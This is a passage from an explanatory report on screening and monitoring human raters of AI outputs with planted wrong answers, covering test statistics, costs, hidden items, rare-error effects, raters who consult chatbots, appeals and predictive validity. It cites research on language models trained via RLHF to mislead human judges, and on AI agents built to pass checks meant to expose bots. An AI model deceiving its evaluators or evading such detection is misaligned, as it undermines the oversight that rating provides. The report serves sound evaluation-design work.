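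The Beta(4, 6) pool is an illustration, and a tester can use candidates' scores to check how much their true rates vary. If every candidate had a true rate of 40%, ten-item scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points from chance alone. In the Beta(4, 6) pool, it would be about 21 points. If the scores vary no more than expected from chance, they give little basis for choosing between candidates. In a pool with the same average true rate but half the spread, a rater who approves none of ten would still have an expected true rate of about 32%.

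Harder items may better distinguish good raters from poor ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a study of tasks on a commercial crowdsourcing platform, found that the best workers clearly outperformed the worst on hard tasks but barely did so on easy ones.

### Weighting raters instead of rejecting them

A pass mark treats two approvals and three approvals as completely different results. The tester can avoid this by keeping most candidates and giving more weight to those who do well.

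Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many gold questions this requires when people estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ questions in total, k of them gold. The gold questions reveal whether the worker tends to guess too high or too low, and the researchers correct the other answers accordingly. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error is proportional to

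(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More gold questions improve the correction but leave fewer answers to the questions that matter. The best compromise is close to the square root of the number of questions each worker answers, or nine or ten gold questions out of 100. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the number rises to about 15.

A yes-or-no verdict contains less information than a price, so a screen that uses such verdicts probably needs more planted items. The paper also describes a method that needs fewer gold questions because it estimates workers' reliability partly from their agreement with one another. With persuasive items, that method could reward raters for sharing the same mistakes, as described earlier.

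### Stopping early for clear cases

Some candidates approve almost every wrong item from the start, and a tester learns little by making them finish. In a sequential test, the tester evaluates the evidence after each item and stops once it is strong enough to make a decision.

To separate 20% raters from 40% raters, the tester compares how well each description fits the results so far. An approval of a wrong item is twice as likely from a 40% rater (0.4/0.2), and a rejection is three-quarters as likely (0.6/0.8). After a approvals and r rejections, the ratio is

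L = 2ᵃ · 0.75ʳ

The tester then sets two limits. For a 5% chance of failing a 20% rater and a 10% chance of passing a 40% rater, the standard approximations are

fail if L ≥ 0.90/0.05 = 18

pass if L ≤ 0.10/0.95 = 0.105

A candidate who rejects the first eight wrong items passes immediately, and one who approves the first five fails. Otherwise, a candidate needs two or three extra rejections to make up for each approval. Both kinds of rater would need roughly 25 items on average, while a fixed test with the same error rates needs about 45. Raters whose true approval rate is near 30% take longest, so the tester should also set a maximum length.

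*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) applies this method to the related problem of when to stop asking workers about the same item. The paper suggests extending it to educational tests that classify students by whether they have mastered a subject. Planted items vary more than the formula assumes, so a tester who uses it should randomize their order. Otherwise, almost everyone could pass because of a run of easy items at the start.

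Bragg and colleagues went further and mixed tests into the work. Their program repeatedly chose whether to give a worker an ordinary question, give them a gold question or replace them. It estimated from the answers whether the worker was skilled and still trying, and allowed for the chance that a good worker would become careless or leave. In simulations, it tested new workers first, then checked them on about one in six questions, and added checks after a mistake.

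The researchers then replayed real answers from three datasets in which crowdworkers had matched names in a sentence to Wikipedia entries. They aimed for 85% accuracy and compared the program with a fixed test, in which workers answered seven gold questions at the start and were dismissed if they got more than one wrong.

| Dataset | No testing | Fixed test | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% accurate, 3,857 answers | 87.5%, 2,895 answers | 90.8%, 2,656 answers |
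| Rajpal | 84.9%, 8,885 answers | 86.8%, 7,629 answers | 87.7%, 6,867 answers |
| LinTag | 76.3%, 3,999 answers | 78.4%, 2,842 answers | 79.6%, 1,253 answers |

The paper reports that adaptive testing earned up to 111% more "reward", a figure that comes from LinWiki and a scoring rule in which each wrong answer cancelled 5.7 right ones. Adaptive testing improved accuracy over the fixed test by 3.3 percentage points on LinWiki and by about one point on the other two datasets. LinWiki had some inaccurate workers who answered many questions, whereas the poor workers in the other two tended to leave early on their own. In LinTag, so few people reached 85% accuracy that no policy could produce data of that quality.

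This suggests that elaborate testing is most useful to a developer when raters stay for a long time. However, the experiment involved ordinary mistakes, and the researchers shuffled each worker's answers, so it couldn't show how well the program works when real workers become careless over time.

### What a screen costs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 45 freelancers through Upwork to judge whether a model had answered questions about a long passage correctly. As a screen, each person first evaluated ten of the model's arguments. The researchers removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and kept 35.

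The paper doesn't give the pay for these ten items. In the main study, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At those rates, the 450 screening judgements would have cost between $675 and $1,350, or about $19 to $39 for each rater kept.

A similar screen for judging computer programs started with 20 people and kept 10, removing those who were very careless or who submitted answers that read like ChatGPT's. Each person evaluated ten programs. The main study paid $1 to $9 per program, depending on the verdict and the rater's confidence. If the screen paid the same rates, it cost between $20 and $180 for each rater kept.

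These sums cover only the candidates' pay. The team had datasets that came with answer keys, but a tester who needs new planted items has to pay experts. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report from September 2026, says experts earn an average of $111 an hour through Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers. Mercor advertised $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour.

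Pay for AI training work as a whole is lower. Dagens PS gives an average of $31 an hour, and the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 in early December. Advertised rates vary widely and may differ from what people receive. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another.

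The budget below uses $110 an hour for experts and $50 for raters. It assumes that an expert takes an hour to write an item, which is a guess, and that two other experts each spend about half an hour reviewing it, close to the clinicians' median in FindTheFlaws. It also assumes that three in ten drafts fail the review, the same rate as for the medical questions. Thirty pilot raters then try each item that passes, and 100 candidates take the test. Pilot raters and candidates spend three minutes per item, and the test has as many items with right answers as with wrong ones.

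| | 10 wrong and 10 right items | 40 wrong and 40 right items |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing drafts | $6,400 for 29 drafts | $25,300 for 115 drafts |
| Pilot | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Candidates' time | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $12,900 | $51,300 |
| Candidates who pass on the wrong items | 26 | 27 |
| Cost for each one who passes | About $500 | About $1,900 |

In the Beta(4, 6) pool, the extra $38,400 for the longer test lowers the passing group's average false acceptance rate from 27% to 24%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers the group will judge. If it judges 50,000, the short test prevents about 6,500 wrong approvals at $2 each, and the longer test prevents about 1,500 more at about $26 each. These estimates assume that each rater's underlying false acceptance rate is the same at work as on the test.

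Rejecting good raters also costs money. About 17 of the 100 candidates in this pool have a true rate of 25% or lower, and the ten-item test would pass 12 of them and reject 5. To replace those five, the tester would have to test about 42 more candidates and pay them $2,100 in total. Some companies avoid this expense by not paying for tests. Dagens PS describes recurring complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that lead nowhere. Good raters with other offers may decline to take an unpaid test.

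Items also become less useful with reuse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool of gold questions is small, workers see repeats and flag them, and it treats cheap production of gold questions as essential. In the budget for the short test, writing, reviewing and piloting the items costs $79 per candidate. That falls to $16 if the same items last for 500 candidates and rises to $315 if the tester has to replace them after 25. Sequential testing would reduce the candidates' hours, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of writing much, because the tester still needs enough items for the longest test.

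The table leaves out the tester's own time for writing instructions, choosing the pass mark and handling complaints. Bragg (2018), in *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing*, argues that nearly every reported success in crowdsourcing required such design work, whose cost researchers seldom acknowledge. For a small job, he adds, it may be cheaper for the person who needs the answers to do the work. A developer that wants a few hundred difficult judgements may do better to pay experts directly.

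### Spending the money on the ratings themselves

A developer could skip screening and spend the money on more rating time instead. Doubling the time from three minutes to six would cost another $2.50 per output at $50 an hour. Wen and colleagues' question-answering raters used the full three minutes they had, so they might well have used more.

Slower work may be more accurate, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later one, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, and raters overall, including those with AI assistance, averaged only 13 sentences an hour. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although the slower pace may have helped and weaker raters may have dropped out. If practice did help, a strict entry test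 might reject people who would soon have improved.

Extra pay for accuracy had less effect. Jain and colleagues doubled raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. On the sentences that were difficult for the AI, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

A second rater helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and unscreened raters approve 40% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones. The first rater approves 80 outputs, 8 of them wrong. Having a second rater check all 80 costs $200 and catches about five of the eight, or $42 for each one caught. On the same assumptions, the short screen prevents wrong approvals more cheaply than a second rater once each rater has judged about 460 outputs, which takes 23 hours.

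This calculation probably overstates how much a second rater helps, because it assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't. If raters who are right 75.1% of the time made independent mistakes, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with about 5.5 raters per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time, so raters must often have made mistakes on the same sentences.

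Persuasive answers could make this worse. If an argument convinces 60 raters in 100 that India grew the most rice, a majority of five will choose that wrong answer 68% of the time, and adding raters will raise that percentage.

A developer may also get more from rating new outputs than from rating the same ones twice. Lin, Mausam and Weld show in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* that classifiers often become more accurate when each training example has a single, less reliable label, because the same budget then covers more examples. They add that relabelling is extremely important in some cases. Extra examples can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that raters share.

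Expert audits can catch errors that ordinary raters share. At $110 an hour and 29 minutes per output, each audit costs about $53, as much as 21 ordinary ratings, so the developer has to choose carefully which outputs to audit. In OpenAI's study of supposedly flawless answers, reviewers found a serious problem in 6% of those they checked without a critique and in 24% of those where CriticGPT had reported one. If experts found problems at the same rates, each problem would cost about $890 to find by auditing at random and $220 by auditing answers where CriticGPT had reported one. A single expert can also be wrong. The clinician approved more than half of the flawed medical answers.

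AI assistance gave the best results for the money in Jain and colleagues' study. Their AI rater searched the web, judged each sentence and reported its confidence. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority vote of human raters instead. On those sentences, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

| Method | Accuracy on all sentences | Rater time per sentence |
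|---|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% | 2.4 minutes |
| Majority of about 5.5 raters | 80.6% | 13 minutes |
| AI alone | 87.7% | None |
| AI, with raters on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | About 2 to 3 minutes |
| The same, with raters seeing the AI's search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% | About 3 minutes |

The times are estimates based on the number of ratings per hour. The combined methods take about as much rater time as a single unassisted rating but are far more accurate. They also concentrate raters' work on a small set of difficult cases, so a screen could use similar cases instead of a sample of all items.

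The gain over the AI alone is small, and it may be exaggerated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. The gain may also not last, since the search results and evidence no longer helped raters once they had more practice. At that point, also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

These were ordinary sentences from an AI model. The method depends on the AI rater being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. A persuasive wrong answer could leave the AI rater confident too, and then no person would check it. A developer can measure this risk by giving the AI rater the same planted items as the human candidates and counting how many wrong answers it approves with high confidence.

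## Placing the items in the work and keeping them hidden

A candidate taking an entry test knows that every verdict counts, and will probably read more carefully than they would three months into the job. The tester can hide planted items in raters' paid work to see how they judge on an ordinary day. The tester can also tell the rater, after they judge each planted item, that it was a test and whether their verdict was correct.

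| Placement | What the rater knows | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Every item counts | The rater's best performance |
| Hidden items in daily work | Some items are tests, but not which | The rater's usual performance |
| Marked items in daily work | Which items were tests, after answering them | The rater's response to feedback, warnings and bonuses |

### Comparing entry tests, hidden items and marked items

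A rater might approve 20% of persuasive wrong answers on the entry test and 35% of similar ones hidden in the work. Part of the gap may be luck, since people who pass a test tend to do worse on the next one. If the gap persists over many items, the rater can find the faults but often doesn't while working. The tester should then look at pay, time limits and fatigue before offering more training.

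Heeba Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes how Qure.ai, a health technology company, uses hidden test items. Three annotators there transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and extract facts from them. Each annotator works through at most two batches of 30 recordings a day. Doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already annotated three recordings in each batch, and the company scores the new annotator's work against theirs. An annotator completes at most six test items a day, but up to 120 in 20 working days, more than most entry tests contain. The recordings are ordinary calls, so the scores measure accuracy rather than resistance to persuasion.

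*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested marked items with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who drew boxes around every face in a set of photographs. The researchers scored the overlap with the correct boxes from 0 to 100, counting a missed face as zero. After a marked gold question, workers saw their own boxes next to the correct ones.

| Marked gold questions | Average score |
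|---|---|
| None | 73.7 |
| All at the start | 75.5 |
| One in every five tasks | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then one in 20 | 75.7 |
| One in every five tasks, with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Frequent at first, with a running score, bonuses, and blocks for repeated failure | 79.3 |

The quality of the work declined as workers completed more tasks, both when there were no marked questions and when they came only at the start. It held steady when the questions continued. This suggests that an entry test can't replace later checks.

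The experiment compared marked questions with no questions, so it can't show whether marked questions work better than hidden ones. In the best-scoring version, the researchers also blocked workers who failed three questions in a row with a low average, so some of the improvement may have come from removing people. Feedback is also simpler for this task, because a worker can see a missed face immediately. A rater who believed the India answer would need an explanation of why exports don't measure the harvest.

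The tester should keep separate pools of marked items for practice and hidden items for monitoring, because an item can't be hidden again once raters have seen it marked.

### When wrong answers are rare

Half of the items in the budget above were wrong, because a test with few wrong answers provides little information about false acceptance. In real work, a good model may be wrong only a few percent of the time, and people may judge differently when errors are rare.

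The clearest evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray of luggage. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people are much less accurate when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people missed 42% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 60% when a tenth did.

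The effect also occurs among experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a breast cancer screening study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Participants missed 30% of the cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with even rarer targets. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

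For a rater, the target is a fault, and missing it means approving a wrong answer. In the experiment, false alarms fell from 2% when half the images contained a target to 0.4% when a tenth did. The earlier formulas give a sensitivity of about 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones. People could therefore tell images with a target from those without one about equally well in both conditions, but their threshold for reporting a target was about half a standard deviation higher when targets were rare.

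Such a shift makes sense for anyone who wants to get as many verdicts right as possible, because a doubtful answer is more likely to be right when most answers are. In the signal detection model, the best threshold for this purpose moves from the midpoint towards approval by

ln(share right / share wrong) / d′

standard deviations. The table applies this to a rater with a d′ of 2.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Rater's threshold | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Verdicts correct |
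|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | At the midpoint | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 5% | Still at the midpoint | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 5% | Moved half as far as the formula implies | 40% | 96% | 94% |
| 5% | Moved the full distance | 68% | 99% | 96% |

If half the answers in a test were wrong, this rater would approve 16% of the wrong ones. At work, the same rater might approve 40% or even 68% of wrong answers and still get more verdicts right overall. People in the search experiment moved their thresholds about half as far as the formula implies, so 40% is the better guess. Judging an argument differs from searching a picture, though, so it is only a guess.

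A test in which half the answers are wrong is still an efficient way to measure sensitivity. To estimate the false acceptance rate at work, the tester needs hidden items and a realistic share of wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, a rater must see 200 items to meet ten wrong ones, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. That would be long for an entry test, but in daily work most of the 200 are outputs that the developer wants rated anyway.

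Planted items also change the share of wrong answers in a batch. If a batch has 27 ordinary items and 5% of them are wrong, adding three planted wrong answers raises the share to 14.5%. Adding one wrong answer and two right ones raises it only to about 8%, but at two batches a day, the tester would then need five days to collect ten verdicts on planted wrong answers.

A developer can also change the rater's incentives. With 5% of answers wrong, the midpoint becomes the best threshold again if the developer penalizes the rater 19 times as much for approving a wrong answer as for rejecting a right one.

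Extra targets may themselves improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that each contained a T and gave feedback, raising the share of all trials with a T to 25%, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without making more false alarms.

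But when students searched for both T and O and the added trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the target most common in the added trials. Similarly, if every planted answer contains invented statistics, raters might start checking numbers and overlook bad reasoning, so the tester should vary the faults.

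Becker and colleagues compare their method with Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require for airport baggage screening. It inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies screeners when they spot one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses to wandering attention. If raters' misses had the same cause, obviously wrong answers hidden in the work would reveal much of the problem. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this tendency to miss rare targets with a tendency to broaden the idea of a target when clear examples become rare. A rater who did the latter would start rejecting acceptable answers.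 The tester can detect either problem by tracking approval rates separately for planted right and wrong answers.

### Keeping raters from recognising the items

Hidden items stop measuring usual performance once raters recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers who cooperate can infer which items are likely to be gold questions, because clients have a limited supply of these questions and reuse them. Neither shuffling the questions nor generating them with a program solved the problem.

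In Checco, Bates and Demartini's *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, workers who knew which questions were likely to be gold spent more time on them but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This is less reassuring for persuasion honeypots, because raters who suspect that an item is planted will look for a fault, and their scores will reflect their best performance. If someone has told them the answer, the score shows only that they remembered it.

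A large pool helps, but the tester also has to limit how many people see each item. Suppose 50 raters each judge 30 hidden items a month, for a total of 1,500 viewings. If no more than 25 raters may see an item, the tester needs 60 new items a month. In the earlier budget, each accepted item cost about $395 to write, review and pilot, so 60 would cost about $23,700. Letting all 50 raters see each item once would halve the cost, but a leaked item would distort more people's scores.

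Some replacement items can come from the work itself. At Qure.ai, a recording joins the pool as soon as trusted people have completed its annotations, so nobody has to maintain a list. A developer that audits approved answers could similarly add the mistakes that experts confirm, which already match the rest of the work in format.

Items written for the test need to match the ordinary ones in length, layout, subject and style. If only planted answers contain a confident three-sentence argument, raters will soon associate such arguments with tests. OpenAI trained models to distinguish edited code from untouched code, and a tester could similarly train a model to check whether planted answers can be told from ordinary ones before using them.

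Every item should have a retirement date, and some should be retired before it. If 20 of the first 50 raters fall for an item but only 8 of the next 50 do, the drop is probably not due to chance. The raters may have improved, or the answer may have spread among them. Giving the later group a new item of similar difficulty would help show which, because improved raters should do well on that one too.

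### Raters who consult a language model

A rater can paste the India answer into a chatbot and ask whether it is correct. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish this partial use from full delegation, in which an AI agent operates the browser and completes the whole task.

Raters can technically delegate all of their work to AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed a wide range of checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose AI. Passing ordinary attention checks therefore no longer shows that a person did the work. Estimates of how often people delegate this way vary widely.

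| Source | What the researchers counted | Other platforms | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Survey answers written with a language model's help | Under 10% on Prolific | Over 80% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% on Prolific, up to about 20% elsewhere | 41% |
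| Preprint funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* | Responses flagged as probably not human | Under 1% across 12 companies | About 16% |

Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the preprint's result and hasn't released its detection tool for outside checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger. These studies all concern surveys, and raters under contract to an AI developer may behave differently. But platforms differ so much that a tester needs to measure the problem in the pool that supplies the raters.

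Agents are easier to detect than people who consult a model. Zhang and colleagues first gave their tests to 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed. Every agent that outside experts built without knowing what the tests were also failed. An agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them always passed, although it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests, and warn that the tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers.

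The most effective test relied on typing patterns, which reveal little about a rater who only clicks "approve" or "reject". *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for tasks of this kind. The tester has a model judge each item and groups the items by its verdict. Within each group, the tester takes how often two raters agree on the same item and subtracts how often their verdicts match on different items.

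Two raters who copy the model always give the same verdict within a group, so their verdicts match 100% of the time both on the same item and on different items, and they score 0. Suppose instead that the model approved a group of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that two independent raters each approve 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Their verdicts would match 79.2% of the time on the same item and 63.5% of the time on different items, for a score of 15.7 points.

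The method worked in simulations of simple cheating, such as copying the model on some items. Raters who form their own view and then combine it selectively with the model's are harder to catch, and according to the paper, catching them may require many checks against ground truth. The method also rewards shared mistakes, so it can't replace planted items.

Rules against using AI reduce its use but do not end it. Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to. Xu and Malkin found that their countermeasures, which included such requests and disabling copy and paste, reduced use but did not necessarily improve answer quality.

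If a rater consults a chatbot on a share u of the items and accepts its verdict, the measured false acceptance rate is

u × (chatbot's rate) + (1 − u) × (rater's own rate)

A rater might approve 40% of wrong answers when working alone, but follow a chatbot's judgment on 70% of the items. If the chatbot approves 10% of wrong answers, the rater's measured rate would be 19%. That rate looks acceptable but mostly reflects the chatbot's judgment, and it could change as soon as the rater used the chatbot less or switched to another model.

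A developer that allows AI assistance should specify the tool, test raters while they use it, and test the tool alone. If raters with the tool do no better than the tool alone, the developer can avoid paying for raters. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, people who discussed questions with a model were less accurate than the model alone.

A developer that forbids assistance could have candidates repeat part of the test under supervision. This is expensive, and nerves may lower some candidates' scores. The developer can also plant wrong answers that popular models approve but pilot raters often reject. A candidate who approves most of these but few other wrong answers may be copying a model, although with only a handful of items this could be coincidence.

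### Notice, appeals, pay and corrections

Raters need a way to defend themselves because they can be wrongly suspected of using AI. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use an AI agent, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 2.4% of the others. It would flag 73 people, including 23 who had not used one. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect written answers, 44 of 100 reported seeing responses from language models. Some had taken action against workers, and the paper warns against penalising people on unreliable signals.

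Raters should know before they start that some items are tests, that some contain false claims, and how the scores affect their work. The tester can explain this without identifying the test items or revealing the share of wrong answers. Knowing that share could change how readily raters approve answers.

Mistakes in the answer key are another reason to allow appeals. On the earlier ten-item test with two approvals allowed, a rater who approves wrong answers 20% of the time has a 68% chance of passing. If one of the ten planted answers is right and the rater has a 90% chance of approving it, the chance of passing falls to 47%. Raters can report such mistakes on marked items but not on hidden ones. The tester can partly make up for this by showing raters the hidden items they failed, once those items are retired, and letting them challenge the key.

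Qure.ai keeps a frozen copy of each answer key, so a later edit can't silently change someone's score. When it raises a pass mark, the new mark doesn't apply to earlier work. If the scoring software fails, the company records the result as "ungradable", not as zero. Reviewers send flawed work back with comments for the annotator to correct. Khan recommends letting annotators answer "I'm unsure" so they don't have to invent an answer. A tester who adopts frozen keys still needs to correct a wrong key openly, and should then rescore everyone who lost marks because of it.

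Entry tests take working time, so the tester should pay raters for them, as the earlier budget assumes. Hidden items take as long as ordinary ones, so the tester should pay the same for them.

Raters may also leave the test believing something false. Thinking India grew the most rice in 2020 does little harm, but believing a false claim about a drug dose could hurt someone. The tester should send every rater who saw a planted falsehood a correction that gives the right answer, identifies the error and cites a source. Raters may not discover the error on their own, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers after researching them.

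A correction reveals which item was planted. The tester can wait to correct a harmless claim until the item is no longer in use. Claims about medicine, law or money need a correction the same day, even if this means replacing the item early.

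## Whether a pass predicts later judgement

A rater might pass an entry test in March by rejecting ten flawed arguments about farming, then in June have to judge an answer about drug doses that contains a mistake nobody planted. The developer is paying for the June judgement, so the screen is useful only if the March result helps predict it. Psychologists call this predictive validity.

A rater who passes the screening may still judge later answers poorly. They may have learned to recognize planted errors but still miss the ones that models make unprompted. They may know a lot about the topic they were screened on, such as farming, but little about a later one, such as medicine. They may also have become tired, careless or more trusting since the screening.

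### The study that would settle the question

A direct test would compare raters who passed the screen with raters who failed it, on work that neither group had seen before:

1. Give the entry test to every candidate, and keep the scores from the candidates and their supervisors.
2. Hire all of the candidates for a trial period, including those who failed.
3. A few months later, give everyone the same set of ordinary model outputs, with some on subjects that the entry test left out.
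4. Have experts check every output, not only the ones that raters rejected. Otherwise the study would leave out the errors that fooled everyone.
5. Compare the two groups' false acceptance rates and sensitivity.

In the invented Beta(4, 6) pool from the earlier calculations, candidates' true rates of false acceptance average 40%. About a quarter of the candidates pass a test that lets them approve at most two of ten wrong answers. The later results depend on how far the differences between candidates carry over to the new work.

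| Share of the difference that carries over | Later false acceptance rate of those who passed | Later rate of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 45% |
| Half | 34% | 42% |
| None | 40% | 40% |

With 100 candidates who each judge 20 wrong outputs, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish the last row from the first, but only just small enough to distinguish it from the second.

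A developer that studied only the people who passed could conclude that a useful test was nearly worthless. If all of the difference carried over, the correlation between the ten-item score and a later 20-item score would be about 0.58 across the whole pool, but only about 0.25 among those who passed, because they all approved between zero and two items and so their scores hardly differ. Hiring some people who failed would help avoid this problem, though it looks wasteful.

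The study would cost about $121,000, compared with $12,900 for the short screen. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each rater has to judge 400 to see 20 wrong ones, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. At the rates used earlier, 100 raters would cost $100,000, and having experts check the 400 outputs would cost about $21,000. A developer could save money by adding outputs that experts already know to be wrong, but would then learn less about how many errors the groups approve at work.

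As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of whether passing such a screen predicts the later judgement of people who rate AI outputs. Teams that screen raters usually dismiss those who fail, as DeepMind did for GopherCite and Wen and colleagues did, so they have no comparison group. Liu and colleagues came closest. They kept everyone, and the people who passed their ordinary gold questions did better on the other pairs. But those pairs came from the same task at the same sitting and had clear answers. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of related abilities, such as detecting lies and recognising false news.

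### How much people differ in detecting lies

Lie detection is an obvious place to look for people who are generally hard to deceive. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so their false acceptance rate was 53%. By the earlier formulas, these averages imply a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −0.2, so people could barely tell lies from truths and leaned slightly towards belief.

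A few people could still be excellent at detecting lies even if average accuracy is 54%. The same two psychologists looked for such people in 2008 and concluded that people differ less in how well they detect lies than in how readily they believe others.

A later analysis of more than 45,000 judgements, *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, reached a similar result by estimating how much of the variation in people's answers came from each source. The identity of the judge explained:

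- 46% of the variation in confidence
- 12% of the variation in whether a statement was classed as a lie or a truth
- less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy

Some judges were habitually confident and others suspicious, but hardly any were consistently more accurate than the rest. Accuracy depended more on the individual message, which explained 21% of the variation in detectability. Most of that, 16.8% of the total variation, came from whether the message was a lie or a truth.

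Such habits could make a screen look more predictive than it is. If the tester plants only lies, a habitually suspicious judge will pass, and pass again six months later, without being any better at telling lies from truths. The follow-up study therefore has to compare sensitivity as well as false acceptance rates.

Screening raters could still work despite these results, because liars give judges very little evidence. In one large review of 158 behavioural cues, most had no connection with lying, and the rest had mostly weak ones. When there is almost nothing to detect, a skilled judge can't do much better than an unskilled one. In a flawed written argument, however, the fault is often visible in the text. A rater who notices that exports don't measure a harvest has a good reason to reject the India answer, whatever they think of its tone. The findings count more heavily against a screen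 in which raters have no evidence to check and must guess whether an adviser is honest.

### Tests of susceptibility to false news and AI persuasion

Research on false news offers more support for a measurable ability. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which people mark headlines as real or fake. The researchers generated thousands of fake headlines with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and took real ones from reliable news outlets. After experts filtered the headlines, the researchers gave the rest to 409 people and used statistical methods to select the best. The full test has 20 headlines and a shorter version has eight, half of them fake in each version.

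The test reports five scores. One measures how well people tell real news from fake news overall, and two measure how well they recognise each type separately. The other two measure distrust, a tendency to call too many headlines fake, and naivety, a tendency to call too many real. These last two are similar to response bias, c, in the earlier formulas.

Maertens and colleagues then gave the test to 7,674 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and found the same structure, with a general ability to tell real from fake underlying the two narrower ones. People who judge some of the headlines well therefore tend to judge others well. This differs from the lie-detection results, possibly because people can compare a headline's claim with what they already know.

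That explanation would also limit what the test can predict about raters. Knowledge of the news may not help someone judge a proof or a contract, and a headline comes without an argument to assess. Maertens and colleagues warn against assuming that all tests of susceptibility measure the same thing. People's answers may depend on their motives in one test and on critical thinking in another. A developer could check the connection with little effort by giving its raters the eight-item version alongside planted items and comparing the scores.

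Direct evidence on AI persuasion is scarcer. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which people spent about 15 minutes role-playing the training of a language model. The exercise made them less susceptible to AI persuasion across several realistic scenarios, without making them reject everything the AI proposed. It also raised their self-reported knowledge of AI, but neither this knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted how far the AI persuaded them (standardised coefficients of −0.04 and 0.04, both indistinguishable from zero).

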